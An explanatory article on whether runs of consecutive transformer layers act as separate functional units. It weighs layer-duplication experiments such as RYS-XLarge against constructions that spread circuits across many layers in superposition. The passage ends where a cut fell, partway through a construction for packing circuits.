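# Are runs of consecutive layers in a transformer separate functional units? Circuits that overlap and spread across depth

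## Layers, circuits and what it would mean for a layer block to be a separate function

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before it predicts the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons), which transforms the information at each token separately. The layers share a design but differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody assigns functions to particular layers, so any division of labour among them develops during training.

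Researchers disagree about whether any layer block, meaning a run of consecutive layers such as layers 45 to 51, carries out a function of its own. Such a function might be a step of reasoning, and one could locate it and then remove or repeat it as a whole. To settle the question, one needs to know how layers pass information to each other and have a definition of "a function of its own" that a layer block could fail to meet.

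### The residual stream

The running list of numbers for a token is its residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update and adds it:

h_next = h + g(h)

Here h is the vector that arrives at the layer, and g(h) is what the layer's attention and MLP parts add to it. Although the notation doesn't show it, g also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, because attention uses them. Kim and Lim (2026) start their analysis of depth from this equation in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. If h is (2, 1) and the layer computes the update (0, 3), the next layer receives (2, 4), with the first coordinate unchanged.

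Applying the equation over and over gives, after n layers,

h_n = h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_1) + … + g_n(h_(n−1))

so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus every update so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer "reads" by multiplying the vector by a matrix of input weights, and "writes" through a matrix of output weights. When layer 40 reads, layer 3's update is still one of the terms in the sum. Multiply layer 3's output weights by layer 40's input weights and the product, which they call virtual weights, gives the strength of the connection between the two layers, with 36 other layers in between. An update stays in the stream until some later layer adds its negative, and there are hints that some neurons and attention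 heads do this kind of clearing.

Layer 46 receives layer 45's update in the same sum as layer 2's, so neighbouring layers have no direct connection of their own. A model also keeps running when someone skips a layer block or runs it twice, because the next layer still receives a vector of the right size that contains all the earlier updates. That the model keeps running is therefore weak evidence about what the block does.

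The equation also leaves open how much layers depend on each other. Take layer i, followed later by layer j, and ignore the rest. The result is

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h + g_i(h))

Kim and Lim compare the last term with g_j(h), the update that layer j would have written if layer i had been absent. If the two are equal, each layer makes its own independent refinement. If they differ, layer j computes something it would not compute without layer i. Suppose layer j adds 1 to some coordinate whenever another coordinate exceeds 2, and layer i raises that other coordinate from 1 to 3. Neither layer alone produces the extra 1. The architecture permits both cases, so only measurements on trained models can show which one holds.

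### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of possible vectors. In a classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". More generally, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the model's vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. If two features have directions W_1 and W_2 and are present with strengths x_1 and x_2, the vector is x_1W_1 + x_2W_2. They note that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they work with several definitions.

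One might expect a vector with two coordinates to hold two features at most. It can hold three, at a price. Give features A, B and C the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature back, multiply the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add up. With only A present the stored vector is (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, as it should be, but the readings for B and C are −0.5, although neither is there. Those false readings are interference. A common operation in neural networks, the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero, and here it removes the problem entirely. It does not help when features coincide:

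| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With two features present, each is recovered at half strength, and with all three present they cancel out. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each one occurs in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.7% of inputs. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that they learned such arrangements, including triangles and pentagons, when the features were rare enough. They said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

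The residual stream is probably crowded. An MLP part typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, as Elhage and colleagues calculated in 2021, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Crowding makes it hard to remove one feature without changing others. In the earlier triangle example, if only B is present, erasing A's direction from the vector lowers B's reading from 1 to 0.75, even though A was never there. It is a further claim that circuits share the neurons and weights they compute with, as well as storage space.

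A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out one computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an 18-layer language model. The prompt names a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, then opens a bracket with the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the traced circuit, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Other features that are active inside acronyms also contribute. The method traces the information that attention moves between tokens but does not explain why attention moves it.

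Under this definition, a circuit need not occupy consecutive layers. The architecture's own parts are not obvious units either. Ameisen and colleagues chose features as their building blocks because whole attention and MLP parts play many unrelated roles across different texts. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) come to a similar conclusion about neurons, attention heads and single layers in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. A block of seven layers might still form a unit, even if none of the seven does so alone.

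### Three conditions for a separable function

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about when a part of the mind counts as a separate module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the best-known account, in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine marks of a module and said a system need only have most of them "to some interesting extent". This section uses three conditions adapted from that debate. A layer block carries out a separable function to the degree that its work is local, specific and self-contained.

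*Local* means that the steps of the computation happen inside the layer block. Layers 45 to 51 only partly meet this condition if they finish a calculation that layer 20 began. The condition is stricter than its counterpart for brains, because a layer block is contiguous by definition, while the Encyclopedia's definition of strong localization requires circumscribed circuitry, "though not necessarily in contiguous areas".

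*Specific* means that the layer block does little else, so damaging it should impair the function and spare others. That result alone proves little, because the impaired function may simply be easier to disrupt. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damaging a second part impairs another function and spares the first. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) adopts this test for artificial networks. The psychologist Sternberg (1999) proposed a similar test for mental processes, called separate modifiability, in which one factor changes process A but not B, and another changes B but not A.

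*Self-contained* means that the layer block needs only its normal input, so that someone can remove, repeat or move it and predict the effect in advance. The layer block must depend on a limited and stable part of the residual stream. Otherwise every layer block would qualify, since each one computes its output from the vectors that arrive and its own weights. The Encyclopedia raises the same problem for minds, where every system would be self-contained if everything it consults counted as input. Later layers must also use the layer block's result without relying on incidental traces of how it was produced. Suppose a layer block adds 3 to a running count. Removing it leaves the count 3 short and changes nothing else, and running it twice adds 6. If it is moved a few layers earlier, it still adds 3, provided the count already exists by then. If a layer block instead puts a name into capitals,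 running it a second time changes nothing.

All three conditions come in degrees. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) treated specialization this way in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, which looked for modules among individual weights. They trained small networks to add or multiply, froze the weights, and then found which weights each operation needed. The operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. In another experiment, networks that had to add two separate pairs of numbers learned addition twice, with few weights in common. Removing the weights for one pair cut a simple feedforward network's accuracy on that pair to about 20% and left accuracy on the other above 90%. Each set of weights was therefore quite specific to its pair, but neither was the only place where the network added.

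A function can also depend on its own set of neurons while sharing its layers with other functions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced those neurons' activations with values from an altered version of the problem. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. But the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, so removing those layers to eliminate formal reasoning would also eliminate much of the physical and social reasoning.

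A model may hold information without having components dedicated to it. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) could tell the academic subject of a question from a model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in three models had more than 60% of its activity on a single subject, and switching off the most subject-selective neurons did little selective damage. By contrast, switching off 2% of neurons, chosen for their activity on Chinese text, badly damaged performance in Chinese and barely affected English. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated neurons form only where the training data divides at the level of tokens. Han and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that "only". Their physical and social problems differ in vocabulary (objects and materials in one, people and feelings in the other), but when they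 controlled for similarity of meaning, the overlap between neurons still carried information about the kind of reasoning. The two teams studied models of very different sizes and chose neurons differently, one by average activity and the other by estimated effect on the answer, which may explain much of the difference in their results.

Armstrong and colleagues also show how much the apparent specificity of a group of neurons depends on what one tests. Their code neurons seemed specific to code when the comparison was only with English, Spanish and Chinese text. But switching them off lowered scores on grade-school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off the same number of random neurons.

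Superposition does not rule out separable functions either, since two functions can share every neuron and still use different directions across those neurons. In recurrent networks (an older design that processes its input step by step), Saha and colleagues found cases where no grouping of neurons separated two tasks well. Their score for double dissociation was 0.00 when they assigned neurons to tasks by selectivity, and 0.47 when they gave each task its own set of directions across the same neurons. For language models they relied mainly on a weaker test, which checked whether sentences with similar meaning or similar grammar lie close together in the matching directions. Directions at one layer also don't show whether a run of layers forms a unit.

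### The dispute

There are three competing views on whether a layer block can be a separate function. The developer dnhkng, in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, holds that the middle layers contain "multi-layer units that need to execute as a whole", based on experiments that run a layer block twice without changing any weights. The second view is that circuits spread over many layers and share the same weights, so a layer block holds parts of many functions but no complete one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, supply one of the main ideas behind this view, which is that two layers can work as "almost parallel branches" and split a single step between them because they read nearly the same stream. The third view is that computation is refined gradually with depth, in broad stages without sharp borders. *A theory of platonic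 representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers of different depths "stretch" the same computation over however many layers they have, provided they have enough. If so, where a stage begins and ends depends partly on how many layers the designers chose. These views differ on whether people can find and change a model's reasoning by choosing a range of layers. A 64-layer model has only 2,080 runs of consecutive layers, few enough to try one by one, and if one of them were a reasoning unit, an engineer could strengthen, study or remove it without understanding any of the features inside. If circuits are spread out, removing a run damages many functions at once, and engineers have to work feature by feature and connection by connection. If refinement is gradual, a range of layers may still be a useful place to intervene, but it has no exact borders to find.

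## The view that consecutive layers form indivisible reasoning units

The best-known case for this view comes from David Noel Ng, a developer known online as dnhkng who studies language models as a hobby. Ng thinks that layers start out undifferentiated, like stem cells, and develop into "organs" during training. In Ng's account, the first layers translate text into an internal representation, the middle layers contain reasoning units that each perform a complete mental operation, and the last layers translate the result back into text.

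### Base64 and Goliath

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, traces the idea to two oddities from late 2023. One was that capable language models could hold a conversation in Base64, a code that turns "What is the" into something like "V2hhdCBpcyB0aGU". When Ng asked for the capital of France in Base64, the model answered "Paris", also in Base64, and it handled multi-step questions too. Base64 tokens are nothing like those of ordinary English, so Ng concluded that the early layers convert any input into a common internal format, the middle layers reason in that format, and the late layers convert the answer back.

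In the discussion under dnhkng (2026), *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, the writer gwern objected that training data scraped from the web must contain plenty of Base64, including emails and whole pages. Ng agreed but thought this helped the argument, because the model had still learned to turn Base64 into something its usual machinery could handle. A second set of reasoning machinery just for Base64 seemed implausible to Ng, since the model behaved much as it did in English. That reply seems right only up to a point. It supports shared machinery, but such machinery could be spread over sixty layers as easily as packed into seven.

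The other oddity was Goliath-120b, which a developer called alpindale released in November 2023. It combines two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-2 70B, named Xwin and Euryale. The recipe from alpindale, in *Goliath 120B*, alternates between them in overlapping stretches:

Xwin 0–15, Euryale 8–23, Xwin 17–31, Euryale 25–39, Xwin 33–47, Euryale 41–55, Xwin 49–63, Euryale 57–71, Xwin 65–79

Goliath has 137 layers, while each of its parent models has 80. At each of the eight joins, the residual stream leaves one model and enters the other seven or eight layers further back. For instance, layer 8 of Euryale receives a stream that has already passed through layer 15 of Xwin. No layer had received the output of a later one in training, so Ng expected nonsense, but Goliath wrote coherent text. Ng thought its performance was decent but not a breakthrough, and alpindale's page has only "coming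 soon" under benchmarks, so the evidence is just that the model worked at all.

This is less surprising because the residual stream keeps earlier updates and both parent models derive from the same Llama-2 weights, so a given direction probably means much the same in each. A reader of Ng's announcement pointed out that nothing would make directions match between two models trained separately. Still, a coherent 137-layer model is good evidence that middle layers tolerate input from later layers, and any scheme for repeating layers depends on that.

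Ng also guessed that alpindale had tried shorter stretches and seen them fail, and so suspected that the translating sections at either end were shorter than 16 layers. Nothing on alpindale's page confirms the guess, but it suggested an experiment in which some of the middle layers run twice. If those layers do the reasoning and can take their own output as input, repeating them might improve a model without any training.

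### The search through Qwen2-72B

Ng tried this on Qwen2-72B, an 80-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Two numbers, i and j, define each modified version. The model runs layers 0 to j−1, jumps back to layer i, and continues from there to the end. In a nine-layer model, the pair (2, 7) gives the path

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8

so layers 2 to 6 run twice. Layer 7, the second number in the pair, is the first layer after the repeated ones. An 80-layer model has 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 such pairs, which makes 3,241 configurations with the original model.

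A full benchmark run on each would have taken years, so Ng needed tests that took minutes. One was a set of 16 arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247 (about 4,200), which the model had to answer without writing out any working. The other was EQ-Bench, where the model reads about a social situation and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions, from 0 to 100. Ng deliberately chose tasks with little in common, because a layer block that improved both was more likely to reflect the model's general structure than a quirk of one task.

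The arithmetic test gave partial credit because models often got a number nearly right but dropped a digit. If the answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245, Ng's program adds a zero to the end, compares the two numbers, and multiplies the result by 6/7 for the missing digit, which gives about 0.86. An answer of the right length with the first three digits correct scores at least 0.99. The test, which Ng calls "guesstimating", rewards good estimates much more than exact calculation.

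The best pair was (45, 52), which means that layers 45 to 51 run twice. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and called the result RYS-XLarge (for "Repeat Your Self"). It came first on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of thousands of models on six benchmarks. The table compares RYS-XLarge with the model Ng started from, using the scores MaziyarPanahi published for that model in *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b*. Ng's own scores match the leaderboard's record in *Adding Evaluation Results*.

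| Benchmark | What it tests | Original | Layers 45–51 run twice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH | a mix of hard reasoning tasks | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Lvl 5 | competition mathematics | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
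| MMLU-PRO | knowledge across many subjects | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

Ng reports the changes as percentages of the original scores, which makes them look bigger. Measured this way, the gain is 17.72% on MuSR and 8.16% on MATH. Those two benchmarks account for nearly all of the improvement in the average. The model got slightly worse at following instructions, although Ng announced better results on every benchmark.

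The result is more convincing than the size of the gains suggests. Anyone who tries 3,240 variants on 16 questions will find some that do well by luck, but their advantage should vanish on new questions. Ng had not used any of the leaderboard's benchmarks in the search, and scores on five of the six still improved. The leaderboard results don't establish whether layers 45 to 51 are special, because they only compare repeating that block with repeating nothing, and repeating layers 44 to 50 might have worked just as well.

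*CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1* (dfurman, 2024) describes a descendant of RYS-XLarge that led the leaderboard in October 2024. According to Ng, the leaderboard's top four models in 2026 were all descendants of RYS-XLarge. Developers had trained these models further, so their rank is weak evidence about the effect of repeating layers alone.

### The recipe argument

The argument for indivisible units depends on the thousands of configurations that scored below the best one. Ng plotted them as heat maps, with the start of the repeated layer block on one axis, its end on the other, and colour showing the change in score. The maps show how the score changes when the block grows, shrinks or moves.

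Repeating one layer almost never helped. Ng takes this as evidence against the idea that each middle layer makes its own small improvement to the output of the layer before it, because repeating a layer should then help a little. Repeating a few layers did not help much either. Repeating about seven did, but repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concluded that the layers in a useful block are like the steps of a recipe, where repeating one step is pointless or harmful but repeating the whole recipe can improve the result.

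An invented example shows why this could be so. Suppose a block of layers improves an estimate of the square root of 16, and the current estimate is 8. Its first layers calculate a correction, (16/8 − 8)/2 = −3, and its last layers apply it, which gives 5. If the whole block runs again, it calculates a new correction from 5, −0.9, and reaches 4.1, close to the true answer of 4. If only the last layers run again, they apply the old correction a second time and reach 2, which is worse than stopping at 5. Now suppose the layer after the block turns the estimate into digits. If that layer is also repeated, the first layers may no longer receive an estimate they can correct. Nobody has found this procedure inside Qwen2-72B, but it has all the properties that Ng's argument depends on, including that the block's output is the same kind of thing as its input.

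The clearest example in Ng's data comes from GLM-4.7, a newer open-weight model. With repetition starting at layer 35, arithmetic improved when the second number of the pair was between 43 and 46, but the benefit collapsed above 46. Ng attributes the collapse to another unit starting there: "Including even one step of the next recipe messes up the current recipe." Ng calls the useful stretch of layers a "math organ", with a border on each side, and notes that the heat map for EQ-Bench has no such patch in the same place.

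One would expect this kind of pattern from a unit, but it is a little looser than "indivisible" implies, because four different endings worked. The second number marks the first layer after the repetition, so the shortest successful block was layers 35 to 42 and the longest was layers 35 to 45. If the unit ends at layer 45, the shortest block helped even without the unit's last three layers, and if it ends at layer 42, the longest block included three layers from outside it.

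The pattern in the arithmetic heat map for Qwen2-72B is even looser. Repeating a block of layers helped from almost any starting point, provided the block ended before about layer 60. It did harm when the block covered only the very first layers or reached into the last 20. This fits Ng's division into input, middle and output sections quite well, but it is weaker evidence for small units inside the middle section, because a block running from about layer 10 to layer 55 would cut across several of them. The heat map for EQ-Bench looked very different, which suggests that the two tasks depend on different layers. The winning pair was the best compromise between the two maps, so layers 45 to 51 need not match the boundaries of any single unit.

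Ng concedes that small models looked more entangled. A defender of the view can say that small models have too few layers to give each function its own, so separate units form only in larger models. That is plausible, but it would limit the view to large transformers.

One reader, hashmap, ran a quick test of Ng's method on an 80-layer model and posted the scores under dnhkng's announcement. The questions were an informal mix, some of them written by an AI system:

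| Configuration | Overall | Mathematics | Reasoning | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 80 layers | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Ng's configuration, 87 layers | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Layers 48–53 repeated two extra times, 92 layers | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Ng welcomed this as a replication, and it does confirm that repeating middle layers can help a great deal, but the borders are different. Layers 48 to 53 leave out the first three layers of Ng's block and add two after its end, and repeating them worked far better than repeating the original block. Hashmap also ran the layers of that block in reverse and saw little difference. If the layers worked like the steps of a recipe, reversing them should have made a large difference. The test was too informal to settle anything, but a careful version would be one of the most direct checks on Ng's argument.

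### The LLM Circuit Finder

Nine days after Ng's article, xlayn (2026) announced a second replication in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*. The announcement came with programs for finding useful layer blocks in other models. xlayn's documentation, *LLM Circuit Finder*, gives the boldest version of the view, that certain runs of layers "act as indivisible cognitive units".

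The main result is that running layers 12 to 14 twice raised the score of Devstral-24B, a 40-layer model, from 0.22 to 0.76 on a logical deduction task. Its score also rose from 0.48 to 0.64 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 0.72 to 0.78 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Each test had 50 questions, so the deduction score rose from 11 correct answers to 38, far too large a gain to be chance. The programming gain is three extra answers and could easily be luck.

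The low starting score on logical deduction is odd, though. The task asks for the order of five objects and gives five options, so guessing would score about 0.20, and a model of this size can probably reason better than that. The original model may often have given its answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise, and repetition may have changed the form as well as the reasoning. Reading the 39 wrong answers would show whether the form or the reasoning was at fault.

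xlayn also doubled layers 7 to 9 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and saw the score on a reasoning test rise from 76% to 94%. That model has 64 layers, so the supposed reasoning unit begins about a ninth of the way up. Devstral's begins about a third of the way up, and Ng's a little past the middle. Ng's anatomy can accommodate all three positions only if translating the input takes very few layers, at least in the Qwen coding model.

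xlayn makes a stronger claim than Ng about borders, saying that shifting the layer block by one layer makes the effect disappear or reverse. The announcement includes no scores for the shifted blocks. xlayn also proposes a pattern in unit size, with three layers in the smaller models and seven in Ng's larger one. This is in tension with Ng's impression that small models are more entangled, because a short unit with sharp borders would be easier to separate from its surroundings.

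Other experiments by xlayn are hard to reconcile with indivisible units. Running layers in the order 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16 produced what xlayn calls a "pure math specialist". This path repeats each layer before moving to the next, so the model never returns to the start of a block. The path also starts inside the supposed unit of layers 12 to 14 and continues past its end. xlayn adds that running a block three times instead of two helped with emotional reasoning more than with mathematics. If so, the effect depends on how the layers are repeated as well as which layers are chosen.

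The project's first announcement said that nothing got worse, but later results showed gains in mathematical and causal reasoning and losses in instruction following and code generation. RYS-XLarge also got worse at following instructions. Repeating a block of layers should not change functions that the block has nothing to do with, so these losses don't show that the block is specific to the tasks it improved, as someone who believes in units might argue.

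### What the view predicts

If layer blocks are indivisible units, their borders should be sharp. Moving either end of a block by one layer should remove most of the gain, and repeating the search with new questions of the same kind should produce the same borders. A gain that fades gradually as the ends move would fit a broad stage better, as would a search that picks layers 45 to 51 with one set of questions and 48 to 53 with another.

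If layers 45 to 51 form an indivisible unit, repeating only layers 45 to 48 or only layers 49 to 51 should achieve nothing. The order of the layers should also matter. Ablation can test the view without repeating any layers. If the steps are useless apart, removing one of the seven layers should damage the function about as badly as removing all seven.

The gains should also be specific to one kind of task. Ng expects separate organs for mathematics and emotion, so repeating the mathematics organ should improve arithmetic and leave EQ-Bench scores unchanged, and repeating the emotion organ should do the opposite. That would be a double dissociation. Layers 45 to 51 can't provide one, because Ng selected them for improving both tasks. They might be a general reasoning unit or a place where two organs overlap. If organs can overlap, a block of layers doesn't necessarily perform all of one function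 and only that function.

Ng's view also affects how to build models that loop their layers. Looping the entire stack would repeat the translating layers, and Ng thinks a model needs only one copy of those. Ng instead suggests alternating ordinary layers with several separate loops, so that each reasoning unit has room to develop. If such units form naturally, this design should do better than a model of the same size and compute that loops everything.

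## The view that circuits share weights and spread across layers

Every layer reads from the same residual stream and adds to it, so the steps of a computation don't have to happen in neighbouring layers, and a single step can be spread over several layers. Opponents of the idea that runs of layers are separate functional units cite this, and also argue that many operations can use the same neurons and weights. Most of their argument is mathematical and concerns what a network could do. There is less evidence about what training actually produces, and almost all of it comes from very small networks.

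### Layers as parallel branches

If a layer reads only from directions that the layer before it does not write to, it computes the same update as it would without that earlier layer. Two such layers, i and j, turn a token's vector h into

h + g_i(h) + g_j(h)

If g_i and g_j are the updates of two MLPs, a single MLP with the neurons of both would have produced their sum. The sum doesn't depend on which layer each neuron is in or which layer comes first.

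Lindsey and colleagues make this point by redrawing two successive layers as parallel branches, with an extra connection that lets the earlier layer influence the later one. A circuit with only one step doesn't need that connection, so its neurons can be in either branch or both. They expect a circuit to be split this way when the model has more layers than the circuit has steps. In their example, the MLPs of two successive layers together combine two features already in the stream into a third, so anyone who studied only one of those MLPs would find half of the operation.

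A three-step circuit can be placed in a 64-layer model in 41,664 ways if the steps stay in order and each has its own layer. Only 62 of these placements use three consecutive layers. These counts are not probabilities, because training may favour some placements. For instance, a result that is ready early is available to more of the later layers, and a circuit that depends on something computed in layer 20 can't start in layer 5. But a gap between two steps does no harm as long as the intermediate result stays in the residual stream.

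The more sequential steps a computation has, the fewer layers each step can spread across. A one-step operation can use the whole stack, but in a chain of ten steps the second can't start until the first is more or less complete. In a 64-layer model that leaves about six layers per step. The branches argument is therefore less convincing for the long chains of reasoning that Ng's view is meant to explain than for short computations. Even so, the steps of different circuits need not begin and end at the same layers.

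Using crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that build up over several layers, which fits the idea that an operation can be split across layers. They caution that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next could simply amplify it. The algebra proves that splitting is possible, but it is a conjecture that training produces such splits.

### Scattering one circuit over the whole stack

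Interpretability researchers have taken the idea to its extreme with a construction that spreads a single step over every layer of a model. It uses AND gates, which output 1 if both of their inputs are 1 and output 0 otherwise. One neuron is enough for a gate:

AND(x, y) = ReLU(x + y − 1)

If both inputs are 1, the sum in the brackets is 1. In every other case it is 0 or −1, and the ReLU turns −1 into 0.

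Take three inputs, a, b and c, and the three gates that combine them in pairs. Reserve three coordinates of the residual stream for the inputs and three others for the outputs. In a 64-layer model, put the neuron for AND(a, b) in layer 5, the one for AND(a, c) in layer 30 and the one for AND(b, c) in layer 48. If all three inputs are 1, the stream develops like this:

| Position in the model | Inputs a, b, c | Outputs ab, ac, bc |
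|---|---|---|
| Before layer 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| After layer 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| After layer 30 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| After layer 48 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

None of the neurons reads an output coordinate, so they can't interfere with each other, and swapping the neurons in layers 5 and 48 wouldn't change the final result.

Deleting layers 45 to 51 leaves the outputs at 1, 1, 0, so the model loses one gate and keeps the other two. Deleting layers 6 to 29 would not affect this circuit, although those 24 layers lie between its first and last neurons. Running layers 45 to 51 twice would give 1, 1, 2. The shortest block of consecutive layers that contains the whole circuit runs from layer 5 to layer 48, and those 44 layers would also contain most of the model's other computation.

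Each gate in this example is still complete in one layer. Cross-layer superposition requires several layers to share a gate. Suppose there are five inputs, a to e, and three neurons contribute to AND(a, b):

- ReLU(a + b + c − 1) in layer 5
- ReLU(a + b + d − 1) in layer 30
- ReLU(a + b + e − 1) in layer 48

Each neuron adds a third of its value to the output for AND(a, b).

| Inputs that are 1 | Correct answer | Output of the full model | Output without layers 45–51 |
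|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| a and c | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| a and e | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| only a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron in layer 5 fires for a and c because it responds to that pair the same way it responds to a and b. The other two neurons stay at zero, which reduces the error. A later layer that treats everything above 0.5 as a 1 would get the right answer in every row, with or without layers 45 to 51, though removing the block would shrink the margin in the first row. The neuron in layer 48 could also contribute to AND(a, e) and AND(b, e), in which case deleting the block would weaken three gates but might not break any of them.

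The full construction starts with a single-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of inputs using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. It then assigns each neuron to a random layer of a deep model. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a network with 100 inputs, of which three are 1 at any time, that approximates all 4,950 pairwise ANDs with 1,000 neurons, each contributing to every output. If those neurons were scattered over a 64-layer model, with separate directions for inputs and outputs, the answers would stay the same. A block of seven layers would contain about 109 of the neurons, or roughly 11% of the machinery for every gate, and no gate would be complete within it. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream halfway through the model would be trained on thousands of partial sums.

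The algebra above for the scattered construction proves that a layer block can contain parts of many functions without containing all of any one. The proof assumes that the inputs stay unchanged in the stream and that inputs and outputs have their own directions. In a crowded stream those directions would overlap, and the output of one layer would disturb what later layers read. Nobody has found such a circuit in a trained language model. Researchers could give convincing evidence of one by understanding an operation in a real model well enough to show that no single MLP performs it.

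### How many functions can share a set of neurons

The single-layer network of ANDs comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). With one neuron per gate, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and subtract 1, as in the five-input example. Averaging the neurons connected to both of two inputs gives the AND of those inputs. False firings average out as long as only a few inputs are 1 at once. The network computes more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

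They proved that the number of neurons needed for all pairs grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, if each input has its own coordinate. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of their number. Both results hold the number of active inputs and the permitted error fixed. The formulas are about very large networks, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), warns against treating them as practical estimates. The power in the first formula is eight, so a million inputs would need about 25 billion neurons, ignoring constant factors. That is fewer than the 500 billion gates, but it doesn't help estimate what happens in an MLP with a few tens of thousands of neurons.

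Chaining such layers is harder because each layer passes its errors to the next, such as an output of 0.33 where the answer is 0. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the layers that compute with layers that push every value back towards 0 or 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network 10,000 neurons wide could then imitate a logic circuit a million gates wide, using two layers per circuit layer and failing on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this multi-layer result as a proof sketch.

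Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to limit how many features can share a network's weights. In a fixed architecture, the weights determine which gates the network computes and the order in which it lists the results. A million different gates have 1,000,000! possible orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits to distinguish them. A network with one square weight matrix and one bit per weight would need about 4,300 neurons to hold that many. More layers or more precise weights would lower the number of neurons, but only by a constant factor. In general, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The bound still holds if the network may make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to the bound and compute their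 gates without error when at most two inputs are active.

Storing features takes much less capacity than computing them. Storing a million features instead of a thousand takes roughly twice as many dimensions, while computing a million gates instead of a thousand takes over thirty times as many neurons. The number of features in a model's residual stream is therefore weak evidence of how many separate circuits the model has. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of gates. A network for one particular list can be smaller, which is why Hänni and colleagues' network for all pairs can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow.

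### Packing whole circuits into one network

A reasoning circuit would presumably take several steps, whereas a gate takes one. In 2025, researchers worked out how to pack many multi-layer circuits into one network, correcting a 2024 version in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. The construction starts with T small circuits, each with d neurons per layer, and a large network with D neurons per layer, which is too few for every circuit to have its own. Only z of the circuits are active on any one input.

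Each small neuron has copies on several neurons of the large network, say six. Two circuits may share at most one of the six, and the allocation changes from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep colliding. The weight matrix of each layer is then a sum with one term per circuit:

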